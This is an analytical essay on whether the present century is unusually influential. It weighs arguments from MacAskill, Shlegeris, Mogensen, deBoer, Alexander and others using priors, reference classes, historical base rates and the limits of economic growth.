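If humanity has a vast future, knowing that we live early in it greatly raises the chance that we are among its most influential people. Suppose that a trillion trillion people will live, and that there is a 1% chance that the million most influential all live before humanity leaves its planet, in a population of perhaps 200 billion. Since we live in that period, our chance of being among the million is at least 1% of 1 in 200,000, or 1 in 20 million. That is small, but it is fifty billion times MacAskill's figure of 1 in a million trillion. This reasoning is compatible with the self-sampling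 assumption, which tells us how to reason only before we learn our position in history.

If being early is so improbable, perhaps we aren't early. Shlegeris concludes that humanity probably has a short future, that we live in a computer simulation of an early period, or that we are very confused. MacAskill replies that it is odd to put almost all the weight on those explanations when we could fail to be the most influential people for many other reasons, such as knowing too little to use our opportunities. His point about influence is fair, but it doesn't explain why we would be so early.

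Shlegeris prefers to estimate the length of the future from present dangers rather than the reverse, because there is more evidence about the dangers. If nuclear weapons alone carry a 0.1% risk of extinction per century, and later centuries are no safer, humanity is unlikely to last more than a thousand centuries. He calculated that MacAskill's original post implied an extinction risk of only 0.00000009% this century if this century is typical, though he noted that this objection doesn't apply to the revised version.

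His last point is a problem for MacAskill's practical advice. If money can grow for thousands of years, people who invest early can do far more good than people who come later. A strong presumption that we are not exceptional would count against that too, so an altruist can't use it to dismiss the chance of doing exceptional good now while still counting on doing exceptional good by saving.

### The doomsday argument

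The idea that we are probably not early goes back to the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) works through a simplified version in which the number of people who will ever live is either 100 billion or 100 trillion. You are 95% confident of the larger number, and you know that you are roughly the 60 billionth person born.

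By the self-sampling assumption, the probability of having exactly that place is 1 in 100 billion if the total is small and 1 in 100 trillion if it is large. The Bayes factor is therefore 1,000 in favour of the small total. Your odds were 19 to 1 in favour of the large total and are now 1,000 to 19 against it. Taking into account only when you were born has raised your confidence that humanity will die out soon from 5% to about 98%.

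Few people accept this, and many who reject it appeal to the self-indication assumption. Under this assumption, the fact that you exist favours possibilities with more observers, in proportion to their number. This multiplies the odds of a total of 100 trillion people, relative to 100 billion, by 1,000, which exactly cancels the doomsday argument and leaves you 5% confident of early extinction.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out an absurd consequence of the rule. Suppose physicists are about to do a cheap experiment to decide between two remaining theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers in the universe as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely. Mogensen thinks she has overlooked her knowledge that she is in a particular place at a particular time, where there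 is exactly one observer on either theory. By the self-sampling assumption, this favours the theory with fewer observers by the same factor of a trillion, so she should wait for the experiment.

Mogensen then tries to revive the doomsday argument by replacing birth order with importance. Suppose that 10 billion people live during the time of perils and that they are the most important people in history, because only they can decide whether humanity survives. They make up 10% of everyone if the total is 100 billion, but only 0.01% if it is 100 trillion. Learning that you are one of them would again favour the small total by a factor of 1,000. He accepts that the self-indication assumption defeats the original argument by cancelling the evidence from your knowing that you are here now. But he thinks the assumption can't defeat this argument too, because using it to cancel a second piece of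 evidence would count it twice.

This last step looks doubtful given the paper's own numbers. Mogensen says that if you know you are here now, you already know that you are among the first 100 billion people. Ten billion of those people are important whichever total is correct. You therefore had a 10% chance of being important under either total, so learning that you are important should not change your confidence in either. The factor of 1,000 applies only if the important people could just as easily have lived at any point in history. So his argument depends on rejecting what Shlegeris finds plausible, that in a long history the influential people would come early.

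Mogensen also considers ways to accept the argument but avoid its conclusion. If the risk of extinction stayed at 15% a century forever, our position would be ordinary, but there would be a better than even chance of extinction within 450 years. The risk might instead fall to almost nothing and rise again when the stars burn out, but by then there would be far fewer future lives left to save. He leans towards the view that we have almost no influence over humanity's survival, like "a herd of triceratops" watching the asteroid come down. Parfit's time of perils would then be real, but nobody living in it would be influential.

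### The leverage penalty

A related argument started with a puzzle that Yudkowsky described in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a number large enough to outweigh your doubts, because a short phrase can describe a gigantic number.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the prior probability of being able to affect a given number of people should fall as that number rises. If the fate of N people depends on one person, only about one in N of them can be that person. Yudkowsky called this reduction a leverage penalty. It is closely related to MacAskill's prior, since both treat being able to affect a great many people as improbable in itself.

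In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky has the stranger offer to save lives instead of threatening to kill people. He worries that people with such tiny priors could never change their minds. If the number of lives were large enough, they would have to keep disbelieving the stranger even after he snapped his fingers and a giant silhouette appeared in the sky. They would also have to reject any evidence, however good, that enough descendants depended on them.

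One way to avoid this is to keep the leverage penalty but look at the expected number of lives instead of the probability alone. Suppose that a million people share equally in deciding the fate of a trillion trillion, so that each is responsible for a million trillion lives. The prior probability of being one of the million is one in a million trillion, and multiplying the two gives one life. With a hundred trillion people to come, each of the million would be responsible for a hundred million lives, with a prior of one in a hundred million, which again gives one life. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 1,000 would raise the expected number to about 1,000 lives in both cases. Yudkowsky found it odd to act on a possibility while hardly believing in it, but he saw no better prior.

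The size of the future therefore affects the probability far more than it affects what an altruist should do, while giving extra weight to early people affects both. At the probability of 1 in 20 million calculated above, the expected number of lives would be fifty billion instead of one.

### Which disagreements matter most

| Claim | Assumption | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| We are among the million most influential people ever | A trillion trillion people to come | 1 in a million trillion |
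| The same | A hundred trillion people to come | 1 in 100 million |
| We are among the million most influential people alive or still to come | A 10% chance that this generation is the last | At least 1 in 77,000 |
| This is the most influential century left | A 1% risk of extinction every century | About 4.65% |
| A pivotal event happens this century | Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 |
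| The same | Laplace's rule, counting lives | About 5% |

These figures differ partly because the claims differ. If about 10 billion people live in a century, only one in 10,000 of them can be among the million most influential, so a claim about individuals starts out far less likely than a claim about their century. Switching between Ord's two versions of Laplace's rule changes the answer by a factor of two, while counting lives instead of centuries changes it by a factor of about 100.

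The chance of early extinction can raise the prior by thirteen orders of magnitude, but not if we assume a long future. The self-indication assumption affects how long a future we should expect, but it doesn't change the prior for a future of a given length. Once we assume a long future, the most important disagreement is about whether early people have special influence. Anyone who puts the probability as low as one in a million trillion must see less than a one in five trillion chance that the million most influential people all live before humanity leaves Earth. MacAskill accepts that early generations deserve extra weight, and he is nowhere near that certain that later people will be among the million most influential.

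## Which past cases should set the base rate?

Treating ourselves as random members of humanity requires very little knowledge of history, but setting a base rate requires looking at past cases and deciding which are comparable. In 2024, two American essayists arrived at figures that differed by a factor of almost a thousand, largely because they counted different things.

### Years, people or progress

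Freddie deBoer's *The Temporal Copernican Principle* responds to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who expects AI to transform civilisation soon. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer supposes that they will last another 50,000. Harari may live for 100 of those 300,000 years. DeBoer asks why anyone should expect one such lifetime to overlap with the most important period. He gives the lifetime's share of the total as 0.33%, but the correct figure is 0.033%.

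From this he drew the temporal Copernican principle, the rule that we should presume our time is not special in human history. Cosmologists make a similar presumption about our place in space. He accepted that special times exist but wanted extraordinary evidence from anyone who claimed to live in one.

The calculation is slightly unfair to Harari because it ignores the length of the period. A 100-year life overlaps with a 300-year period if it begins anywhere in a 400-year span, which raises the chance to 0.13%. A bigger problem is that deBoer thinks some periods were special. He argues that the inventions of about 1830 to 1970, such as electrification, sanitation and flight, did far more for people than anything since. Those 140 years are 0.05% of his 300,000. By his own account, a person in 1900 who assumed the times were ordinary would have been wrong.

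Scott Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the right way to divide up history depends on the event. Asteroids strike at random times, so deBoer's division by years is correct for them. The greatest playwright ever could be anybody, so the chance that this person is alive now equals the share of all humans ever born who are alive now, about 7%. Inventions come with technological and economic progress, and a large part of that progress is recent.

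Alexander tried several ways to measure the share of economic growth that fell within one lifetime. World output roughly tripled during deBoer's life, from $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion, so two thirds of all growth in dollars happened in those four decades. But by that measure, a slightly better modern tractor would matter more than the invention of farming. He preferred to measure proportional growth, which treats every doubling as equal. This gave about 20% for output and 15% for productivity, and he settled on 15% as the prior probability that the most important advance so far falls within one lifetime.

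He then adopted the economist Robin Hanson's definition of a "singularity" as an economic change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. There have been two such changes, so he doubled 15% to get about a 30% chance of another in our lifetime. But doubling 15% gives the expected number of events, 0.3. If the events occur at random, some lifetimes would contain more than one, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%.

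The figure also depends on continued growth. A "lifetime" here means deBoer's life so far, a little over forty years. To match it, the world economy would have to triple again in the next forty-odd years, which takes growth of about 2.6% a year. The chance of a third great change falls to 11% if growth is only 1% a year, and rises to 45% if growth stays at 2.6% for twice as long.

The estimate also depends on where the growth is measured from. If a tripling is 20% of all proportional growth, world output has grown about 240-fold, from roughly half a trillion dollars. The world economy was about that size in the sixteenth century, thousands of years after the agricultural revolution that Alexander counts as one of his two events. If we instead start when farming began, and assume that five million people were each living on the equivalent of $500 a year, output has grown 48,000-fold. DeBoer's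 lifetime then contains about 10% of the growth, and the chance of a third change is 18%. All of these figures are hundreds of times deBoer's, but they are for a less demanding claim. DeBoer asked about the most important period in all of human history, including the future, while Alexander estimated the chance that any cause would produce one more change as large as two earlier ones.

Alexander had only a partial answer for the end of humanity. If everyone died tomorrow, about 7% of all the people who ever lived would have been right to expect the end in their lifetime, so it would not be an absurd coincidence for them to be right. He recognised that this figure isn't the probability that everyone will die soon, which he did not know how to calculate.

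### Can a time be typical?

DeBoer borrowed his principle from cosmology, where it is disputed whether the principle also applies to time. The astronomers Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, argue that "typical" has a clear meaning in space because the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales. Astronomers can average over a big region and compare our surroundings with that average. The history of the universe has no such average, because its future will not resemble its past. For example, galaxies are using up the gas from which stars form. Averaged over an endless future, the rate of star formation is zero, so any era with new stars would count as abnormal. They compare calling the present typical to leaving a football match at half-time on the assumption that the score so far is typical.

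They add that they aren't endorsing chronocentrism, because being unable to show that our time is typical doesn't make it special. They also accept presuming that a time is typical of a limited period, provided that whatever is being compared behaves fairly uniformly throughout that period. DeBoer limited himself to human history, but technological change has been far from uniform over those 300,000 years. His principle would work better for comparing decades since 1950, for example.

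### The reference class problem

An insurer wants to know how likely John Smith is to live another ten years. He is fifty and English, and he has tuberculosis. Fifty-year-olds, Englishmen and people with tuberculosis have different death rates, so the estimate depends on which group the insurer uses. The Victorian logician John Venn saw this difficulty, which philosophers now call the reference class problem. Narrowing the class to people who share all of Smith's characteristics doesn't solve it, because that class contains only Smith.

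Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem arises in some form under every leading interpretation of probability, including those that define it as a frequency or as a degree of belief. His remedy is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. Smith's chance of survival given that he is fifty can then differ from his chance given that he has tuberculosis without contradiction. That removes the paradox, but an insurer still has to decide which probability to use when setting Smith's premium.

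Insurers can at least collect more data. With millions of customers, they can learn which characteristics matter and still have enough fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis to calculate a base rate. Nobody can do the same for turning points in history, because there have been too few.

Narrowing the class can also change the answer completely. One reader objected to deBoer that only about one flight in ten million ends in the loss of the aircraft, but that this is no comfort to passengers who have just seen a wing come off. The reader compared the invention of nuclear weapons to losing the wing. Both sides in the argument about AI could accept this reasoning and still disagree about whether anything has happened that makes the general base rate misleading.

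### Six classes

Of fourteen well-known claims of epochal change, from the apostle Paul's to C. P. Snow's, about six turned out right, four were partly right and four were wrong, but these are famous cases, not a random sample. Logic sets a firmer limit on the boldest version of the claim, that no century will ever matter more than one's own. Li Si, Paul, the Yellow Turbans, Luther, Paine, Miller, Baruch and today's believers lived in eight different centuries. If all of them had made that claim, at most one of the eight (12.5%) could be right. Each additional century with believers lowers that limit.

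People have listed well over a hundred dated predictions of the end of the world, and none has come true. We can learn almost nothing from this about the risk of extinction, for reasons explained below. Predictions of lesser disasters have a mixed record, and some, such as warnings of a second world war, were correct.

*Claims about new technologies.* In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002, experts consulted by Richard Albright judged that fewer than half had arrived in time, though the share was about 80% for computers and communications. That gives some support to people who expect AI to become more capable. But Kahn and Wiener were forecasting inventions, and most inventions on such a list could arrive without starting a new age.

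The base rate could be set from past claims that most specialists accepted, but nobody has counted them. The nearest evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments of the 1980s and 1990s, in which more than a quarter of the events that experts called certain did not happen. A claim that specialists are sure of might therefore have a probability somewhat under 75%, though Tetlock's questions were about politics and economics over a few years. AI specialists are far from sure that AI will transform the world, and some of their predecessors were badly wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

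*General-purpose technologies* spread through most of an economy and change how people do many kinds of work. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 in *Economic Transformations* (2005), from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology, which they expected to qualify later. The farming and industrial revolutions were the only two of their scale, but at least four of the 24 technologies were central to them: domesticated plants, domesticated animals, the steam engine and the factory. If AI is a general-purpose technology, these counts suggest a chance of 8% (2 in 24) to 17% (4 in 24) that it will change the world as much as those revolutions did. The list can't show how likely AI is to become one, because it leaves out technologies that failed to spread.

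The research group AI Impacts has done the most careful count of sudden jumps in technology. It calls progress a discontinuity when one advance takes a technology far ahead of its trend, and it measures the size of the jump in years. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year, then goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years.

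AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which continued until 2020, examined 38 trends and found that 12 of them (32%) had at least one jump that clearly broke with the trend and equaled a century or more of progress at the previous rate. On average, each trend had about one such jump per thousand years. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) traced these jumps to ten events, several of which affected more than one trend. The team sought out trends that were likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

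*A prior for technological discontinuities* started from a less selective list, 50 technologies in a Wikipedia history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about sudden jumps. It classed 12 of the 50 (24%) as having had a big discontinuity, and guessed that about four would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. One person made these judgements, mostly from Wikipedia entries. The paper estimates that a technology has roughly a 10% chance of ever making such a jump and, if it does make one, about a 1% chance of making it in any given year. This gives a typical technology about a 5% chance of a jump between now and 2100, compared with 7% using AI Impacts' rate.

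The dates were also uneven, with the earliest big jump, printing, around 1450 and the next not until about 1850. Leaving out printing and counting from no earlier than 1750, the average wait for a big jump was 88 years. For AI, the post raised the 10% to 30% and the annual rate to 2%, which would mean a 23% chance by 2100, with the caveat that the adjustment had no principled basis. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* stayed closer to the base rate. AI Impacts did not find the arguments for treating AI as an exception compelling, but considered the question still open.

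A jump of this sort is different from a turning point in history. The Eiffel Tower raised the record for tall structures to a height that the earlier trend would have taken about 10,000 more years to reach. Nuclear weapons made a smaller jump, of about 7,000 years, in the energy released per kilogram of explosive. Penicillin caused no jump of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis, and the best chess programs improved without one from 1984 to 2018. AI could transform the world by improving steadily, or it could jump suddenly on a measure that hardly matters.

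| Reference class | Size | Hit rate | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of epochal change | Unknown | About 6 of 14 famous cases; at most 1 in 8 for claims about all time | At most 12.5% that this is the most important century ever |
| Prophecies of the end of the world | Well over 100 | None | Almost nothing |
| Claims about new technologies | 100 forecasts from 1967 | Under half; about 80% in computing | Good odds of further inventions, nothing about their importance |
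| Claims most specialists accept | Unknown | Under 75% for events that experts called certain | Less than that, as specialists are unsure |
| General-purpose technologies | 24 | 2 to 4 on the scale of farming or industry | 8% to 17% for a change on that scale |
| Measured jumps in technology | 38 trends, or 50 technologies | 32%, or about 8% | 5% to 7% for a large jump by 2100 |

### Choosing a convenient class

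Someone who doubts that AI will matter much can compare predictions of its importance to failed prophecies, while a believer can compare AI to farming and steam power. Each can then accuse the other of ignoring the historical record. Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers on AI call this "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky objects that base rates have worked in cases like predicting when you will finish your Christmas shopping, where you have done nearly the same thing many times. Under his proposed test, a comparison is only an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another.

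AI fails the test for most narrow classes. It differs from bridges and particle accelerators more than those differ from the other machines on AI Impacts' list. But a class can also pass the test because its members have little in common. AI would fit easily among the 24 general-purpose technologies, which include things as different as the wheel, writing and lean production. A hit rate from such a mixed class deserves less confidence.

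Forecasters often call the use of base rates "the outside view", as opposed to reasoning from the details of a case. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, argued in 2021 that people should stop using the phrase. It originally meant working out how often something had happened in a reference class of similar cases. He found people also using it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. Experiments support the original method, and he thought people trusted the looser ones because of its reputation.

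One reader replied that people usually make it clear which method they mean, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would be enough. Either habit would have helped in the 2024 exchange. DeBoer combined a base rate, one life out of 300,000 years, with a correction for people's tendency to overrate their own time. He didn't say how large the correction should be, so readers can't tell how much of his scepticism comes from it and how much from the base rate.

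Alexander attacked a cruder use of past cases in another essay that year. Someone had argued that fears about AI were mistaken because people once feared coffee, which turned out to be harmless. Alexander answered that people have also worried too little, for instance about tobacco and leaded petrol. The coffee story would support a general rule only if false alarms outnumbered ignored warnings, and he doubted that anyone had shown this. The coffee example was also poor, since kings feared that people would plot revolutions in coffee houses, and people sometimes did plot them there.

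Alexander looked for a stronger version of the argument. A false alarm might be weak evidence if someone had picked it at random from all past fears, but a person who goes looking for false alarms will always find one, however rare they are. He admitted that his own side does the same thing with the story of Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms the day before Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That story shows only that a confident expert can be wrong, which nobody disputes.

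### Why nobody records a correct prediction of extinction

A correct prediction of human extinction would leave no survivors, so anyone alive will find that all past predictions of it failed, however dangerous the world is.

Imagine 2,000 inhabited planets. On half of them the risk of extinction is 1% a century, and on the other half it is 50%. After ten centuries, about 904 of the safer planets and about one of the dangerous ones still have people. Historians on the surviving dangerous planet have the same unbroken list of failed prophecies as everyone else, so the list doesn't help anyone tell which kind of planet they live on.

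Survival itself might be evidence of safety, because in this example nearly all the survivors live on safer planets. Philosophers disagree about how much it should reassure people who can observe only one planet. But a long record of survival is evidence only about dangers that existed throughout it. Humans have lived with supervolcanoes for about 200,000 years and with nuclear weapons for less than 100, and they have no comparable record with AI systems more capable than themselves.

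Counting disasters that leave survivors is a better guide to the risk of extinction. Alexander used near misses this way, and thought humanity had probably come closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Nobody could have started a nuclear war in the Stone Age, so it is not a strange coincidence that this happened in the last 41 of humanity's 300,000 years, though deBoer's reasoning would make it one. Counting near misses has a milder form of the same bias, because the nearest ones were the most likely to have killed everybody.

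This effect applies only to predictions of extinction. If a prophet announces a new age, people will be around to see whether it arrives, so failed predictions of that kind count in full.

### When every generation is right

Suppose an economy doubles every century, growing by 1 unit in the first century, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 8 in the fourth. It grows more in each century than in all the earlier ones combined, so people in every century could correctly say that theirs had seen more change than all of history before it.

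If each century's importance were a random draw from the same range, people in the hundredth century who called it the most important so far would have a 1 in 100 chance of being right. If importance were instead measured by output, and output doubled steadily, they would certainly be right. So a sceptic who uses a 1% base rate to dismiss the claim that "this is the most eventful century so far" has assumed that change doesn't accelerate, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

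Acceleration doesn't support the claim that no later century will matter as much as one's own. If it continues, each generation that makes this claim will be wrong, and only the last one before the acceleration stops can be right. The long series of people who called their own times unprecedented therefore doesn't prove that they were deluded, but it is a reason to doubt the further claim that nothing like it will happen again.

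The result also depends on how one measures change. An economy that doubles every century grows at the same proportional rate in each, so no century stands out. For each generation to be right on that measure too, the growth rate would have to keep rising. DeBoer thinks progress has slowed since about 1970. If so, people born since then could be the first in a long time to be wrong when they call their own period the most eventful so far.

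### Choosing and averaging classes

Choosing a reference class requires first deciding what would count as a turning point. A sudden jump, a change on the scale of farming, and the most important century of all time are different events, and a base rate for one is weak evidence about the others. It also helps to use a list compiled for another purpose, such as the Wikipedia history of technology, because its compiler had no reason to favour either answer. The list should include failures, because a list of only successful technologies can show how large their effects were but not how likely a new technology is to succeed.

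Often several classes remain, and a forecaster can combine them instead of picking one. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson combined several estimates of when AI would be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance by 2036 if each year since research began in 1956 counted as one attempt. But the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten, which is far too high for an ambitious research project.

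Davidson therefore looked at other ambitious technologies that scientists had tried to build, and at technologies that had transformed work and society. He concluded that the first-year chance of success should have been between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives a 4% chance of success by 2036. Counting researchers' working years instead of calendar years raised this to 8%, and counting growth in computing power raised it to 15%. He thus faced the same choice of units as deBoer and Alexander. His weighted average was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. He deliberately ignored how capable AI systems already were, so the figures are best read as a starting point from 2021.

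A combined forecast should give more weight to the estimates that better fit what has already happened. Suppose someone in 1956 trusted Laplace's rule and Davidson's 1-in-300 version equally. Laplace's rule gave a 1 in 65 chance that researchers would still not have succeeded after 64 years, while Davidson's version gave 82%. They had not succeeded by 2020, so the weight on Laplace's rule should have fallen from 50% to about 2%. Laplace's rule then gives a 20% chance of success by 2036 and Davidson's version gives 4%. The weighted forecast is 4.5%, compared with 12% for a simple average.

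When two reference classes give very different base rates, the higher one usually determines most of the average. A person who is 90% sure that the right base rate is one in a million, and 10% sure that it is 10%, should start from about 1%. To start near one in a million, they would have to be almost certain that the lower rate is right. Averaging makes sense only if both classes concern the same claim, so we cannot average Alexander's chance of another change as large as farming with MacAskill's prior that we are among the most influential people ever.

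The general-purpose technologies suggest 8% to 17% for a change on the scale of farming or industry, and the calculation by share of progress gives 11% to 45% per lifetime for a change from any cause. A starting point of 10% or 20% for AI this century seems reasonable, and 5% or 30% would not be obviously wrong. Past cases can set an upper limit but not a base rate for the claim that no later century will matter as much, because none of the later centuries has happened yet.

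## Is the present unusual in ways that can be measured?

Several features make the present unusual regardless of what AI does: very fast economic growth, a population that lives on a single planet, weapons that could kill most people, and the large share of all humans ever born who are alive now. How long each feature will last matters as much as how new it is, because a feature that our century shares with the next fifty centuries can't show that ours is the turning point.

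### Two thousand years of growth

*Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post based on estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The growth rates below follow from these doubling times.

| Year the doubling ended | Years it took | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1570 | About 600 | 0.12% |
| 1765 | 200 | 0.35% |
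| 1860 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 1900 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1940 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1960 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 1975 | 15 | 4.7% |
| 1995 | 20 | 3.5% |

According to Open Philanthropy, output doubled again between 2000 and 2019. Over a seventy-year life, the economy would grow by about 5% at the rate in the first row, but elevenfold at 3.5% a year. The fastest doubling ended in 1975, so growth is now below its peak but still far above the historical norm.

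In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divided two million years of economic history into growth modes, long periods that each have their own typical growth rate. He fitted a curve to 54 estimates of world output and found three modes. The economy doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode, which took over around 4900 BC, and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. Each later mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before.

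The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson's curve moves gradually from the farming rate to the industrial one, and industry overtakes farming only in 2020. At that point the curve implies growth of about 5.5% a year, or a doubling every 12 or 13 years, so growth from 2000 to 2019 was slower than it predicts. A simpler version of his model gives industry a more realistic doubling time of 15 years, but needs an extra mode that he found hard to interpret. From data up to 1900 alone, the simpler version predicts 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred curve predicts 22-fold. He also suggested that another mode, with a doubling time of about two weeks, might begin within a century, but two past transitions between economies are very little evidence for that.

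The early figures are unreliable. DeLong inferred output from population by assuming that most people lived close to subsistence, and Hanson had only two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson called the early data "pretty poor". Another modeller, in the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, doubted that fancy mathematics gives more insight into such bad data than verbal debate. These problems matter for claims about exactly how growth accelerated, but they hardly affect the contrast with today. Even if growth before the year 1000 was ten times as fast as the table shows, it was only a fifth of the recent rate.

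### Why growth at this rate must end

MacAskill calculates that if the world economy grew by 2% a year, well below its current rate, for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Total growth would be about 10^86-fold, so his figure assumes roughly 10^67 atoms. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, uses a higher upper estimate of 10^70 atoms. That would lower the result to 10^16, which is no more believable. Hanson made the original calculation in 2009 with faster growth. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes his result that an economy doubling every fifteen years would grow 10^200-fold in 10,000 years.

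Some readers objected that people might keep creating more value from the same atoms by making better experiences. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky answers by supposing that one blissful second is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a year of such seconds. Growth of 2% a year would reach even that total in about 9,000 years. (His own figure is 9,150 because he overstates the number of seconds in a year tenfold, which adds only 116 years at this growth rate.) He concedes that this doesn't prove such growth impossible.

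A reader in the EA Forum discussion *This can't go on* argued that information is the real limit on economic growth. Physics limits how much information a region of space can hold, and the reader estimated the galaxy's maximum at about 4 × 10^106 bits. An economy that started with a single bit and grew by 2% a year would reach that maximum in about 12,400 years. At that rate, raising the limit by a factor of 10^36 adds only about 4,000 years of growth.

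Energy use would have to stop growing much sooner. In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy assumes that it keeps growing at its recent rate of about 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century. At that rate, in just over 400 years people would use more power than all the sunlight reaching the Earth provides, and their waste heat would raise the planet's surface to the boiling point of water. In 1,300 years they would need the Sun's entire output.

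An economy can grow without using more energy, and the energy used per dollar of output has been falling by about 1% a year. Murphy doubts that growth can continue for long once energy use levels off. If physical goods made up half of the economy and all growth came from elsewhere, their share would fall to 5% after a century and 0.5% after two. He thinks food and energy could never become that cheap, because everyone needs them and the supply is limited. This part of his argument is weaker. If physical goods kept a quarter of all spending and did not grow, while everything else grew by 3% a year, statisticians would still record growth of about 2.25%.

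The atoms calculation therefore gives the safer limit, which is thousands of years away. Karnofsky concludes that this century will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time. That would make it very unusual, though not unique, in a history lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries.

### Has the fastest progress already happened?

The economist Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the century from 1870 to 1970 transformed daily life in the United States more than any other. In 1870 hardly any American homes had running water and none had electric light. By 1970 nearly all had both, a change that a country can make only once. By Gordon's figures, output per hour grew by about 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8% from 1920 to 1970, and 1.6% from 1970 to 2014.

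Physical limits give his argument some support. The writer Magnus Vinding points out in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that electric motors are already around 90% efficient, so no invention can double their efficiency. Murphy notes that LED lamps are ten times as efficient as old-fashioned bulbs but could improve only another threefold.

American productivity growth has picked up since Gordon wrote, but only to its post-war average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports that output per hour in businesses outside farming grew by 2.2% a year between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2026. That is faster than the 1.5% of 2007 to 2019 and the same as the average since 1947. The higher figure in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) is an annualised rate for a single quarter, and productivity was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier. One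 quarter's figure means little, partly because it may be revised. The Bureau had just raised its figure for the previous quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%.

These figures favour deBoer's view that progress peaked before about 1970 over the claim that change has never been so fast. They are less useful for judging whether a time is decisive, because the atomic bomb did not raise output per hour, and a new technology affects productivity statistics only after many firms have learned to use it.

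### One planet, eight billion people and nuclear weapons

MacAskill gives three reasons for thinking that a period when everyone lives on one planet is unusually influential. The first is Parfit's point that a single disaster can end human history. The second is that the population and economy are tiny compared with those of a civilisation spread across many stars, so a given sum of money is a larger fraction of the total. The third is that people can reach almost anyone else instantly, while a message to the nearest star takes four years.

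MacAskill considers this an important argument, but he doubts that spreading to other planets would reduce the danger much. The risk of a large asteroid strike is about one in a million per century, and astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across. Many mammals survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and humans are much better equipped to survive one. People who study extinction risk worry more about weapons and hostile machines, and an enemy determined to kill everyone could follow settlers to another planet.

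Humanity may also stay on one planet for thousands or tens of thousands of years. Even after people settle the rest of the solar system, they will still be able to influence one another easily, because light takes only about an hour to travel from one side of the asteroid belt to the other. Living on a single planet therefore sets our time apart from a distant interstellar future, but not from the year 3000.

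The number of people alive today is also unusual. By the figure Alexander used, about 7% of all humans born so far are alive now. In 1800 the share was roughly 1%. More people make more discoveries, which may explain why so many discoveries are recent. Karnofsky notes that 553 of the 654 pages (85%) in Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery, which begins in 4 million BC, cover the years after 1500. A reader in the *This can't go on* discussion replied that more than a fifth of all humans were born after 1650. Population explains part of the pattern, but the recent share of pages is still far larger than the recent share of births.

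Each member of a larger population has a smaller share of the total, so a large population does not make its members influential. Today's population is large compared with any earlier generation but small compared with the interstellar civilisation MacAskill imagines, and his argument about money depends on it being small. Being early, being few and living on one planet largely go together, as MacAskill said in the interview *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Treating them as independent evidence counts much the same fact several times.

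Mogensen reports that Toby Ord's case for the hinge rests mainly on the claim that human-made risks to survival first exceeded natural ones with the arrival of nuclear weapons. This is plausible, since even the 0.1% risk of extinction per century that Shlegeris used as an illustration is a thousand times the risk from asteroids. But Parfit himself said in his Oxford talk that nuclear war probably wouldn't end human history. A full-scale war might kill most people, largely through famine if smoke blocked the sunlight, and still leave many millions alive.

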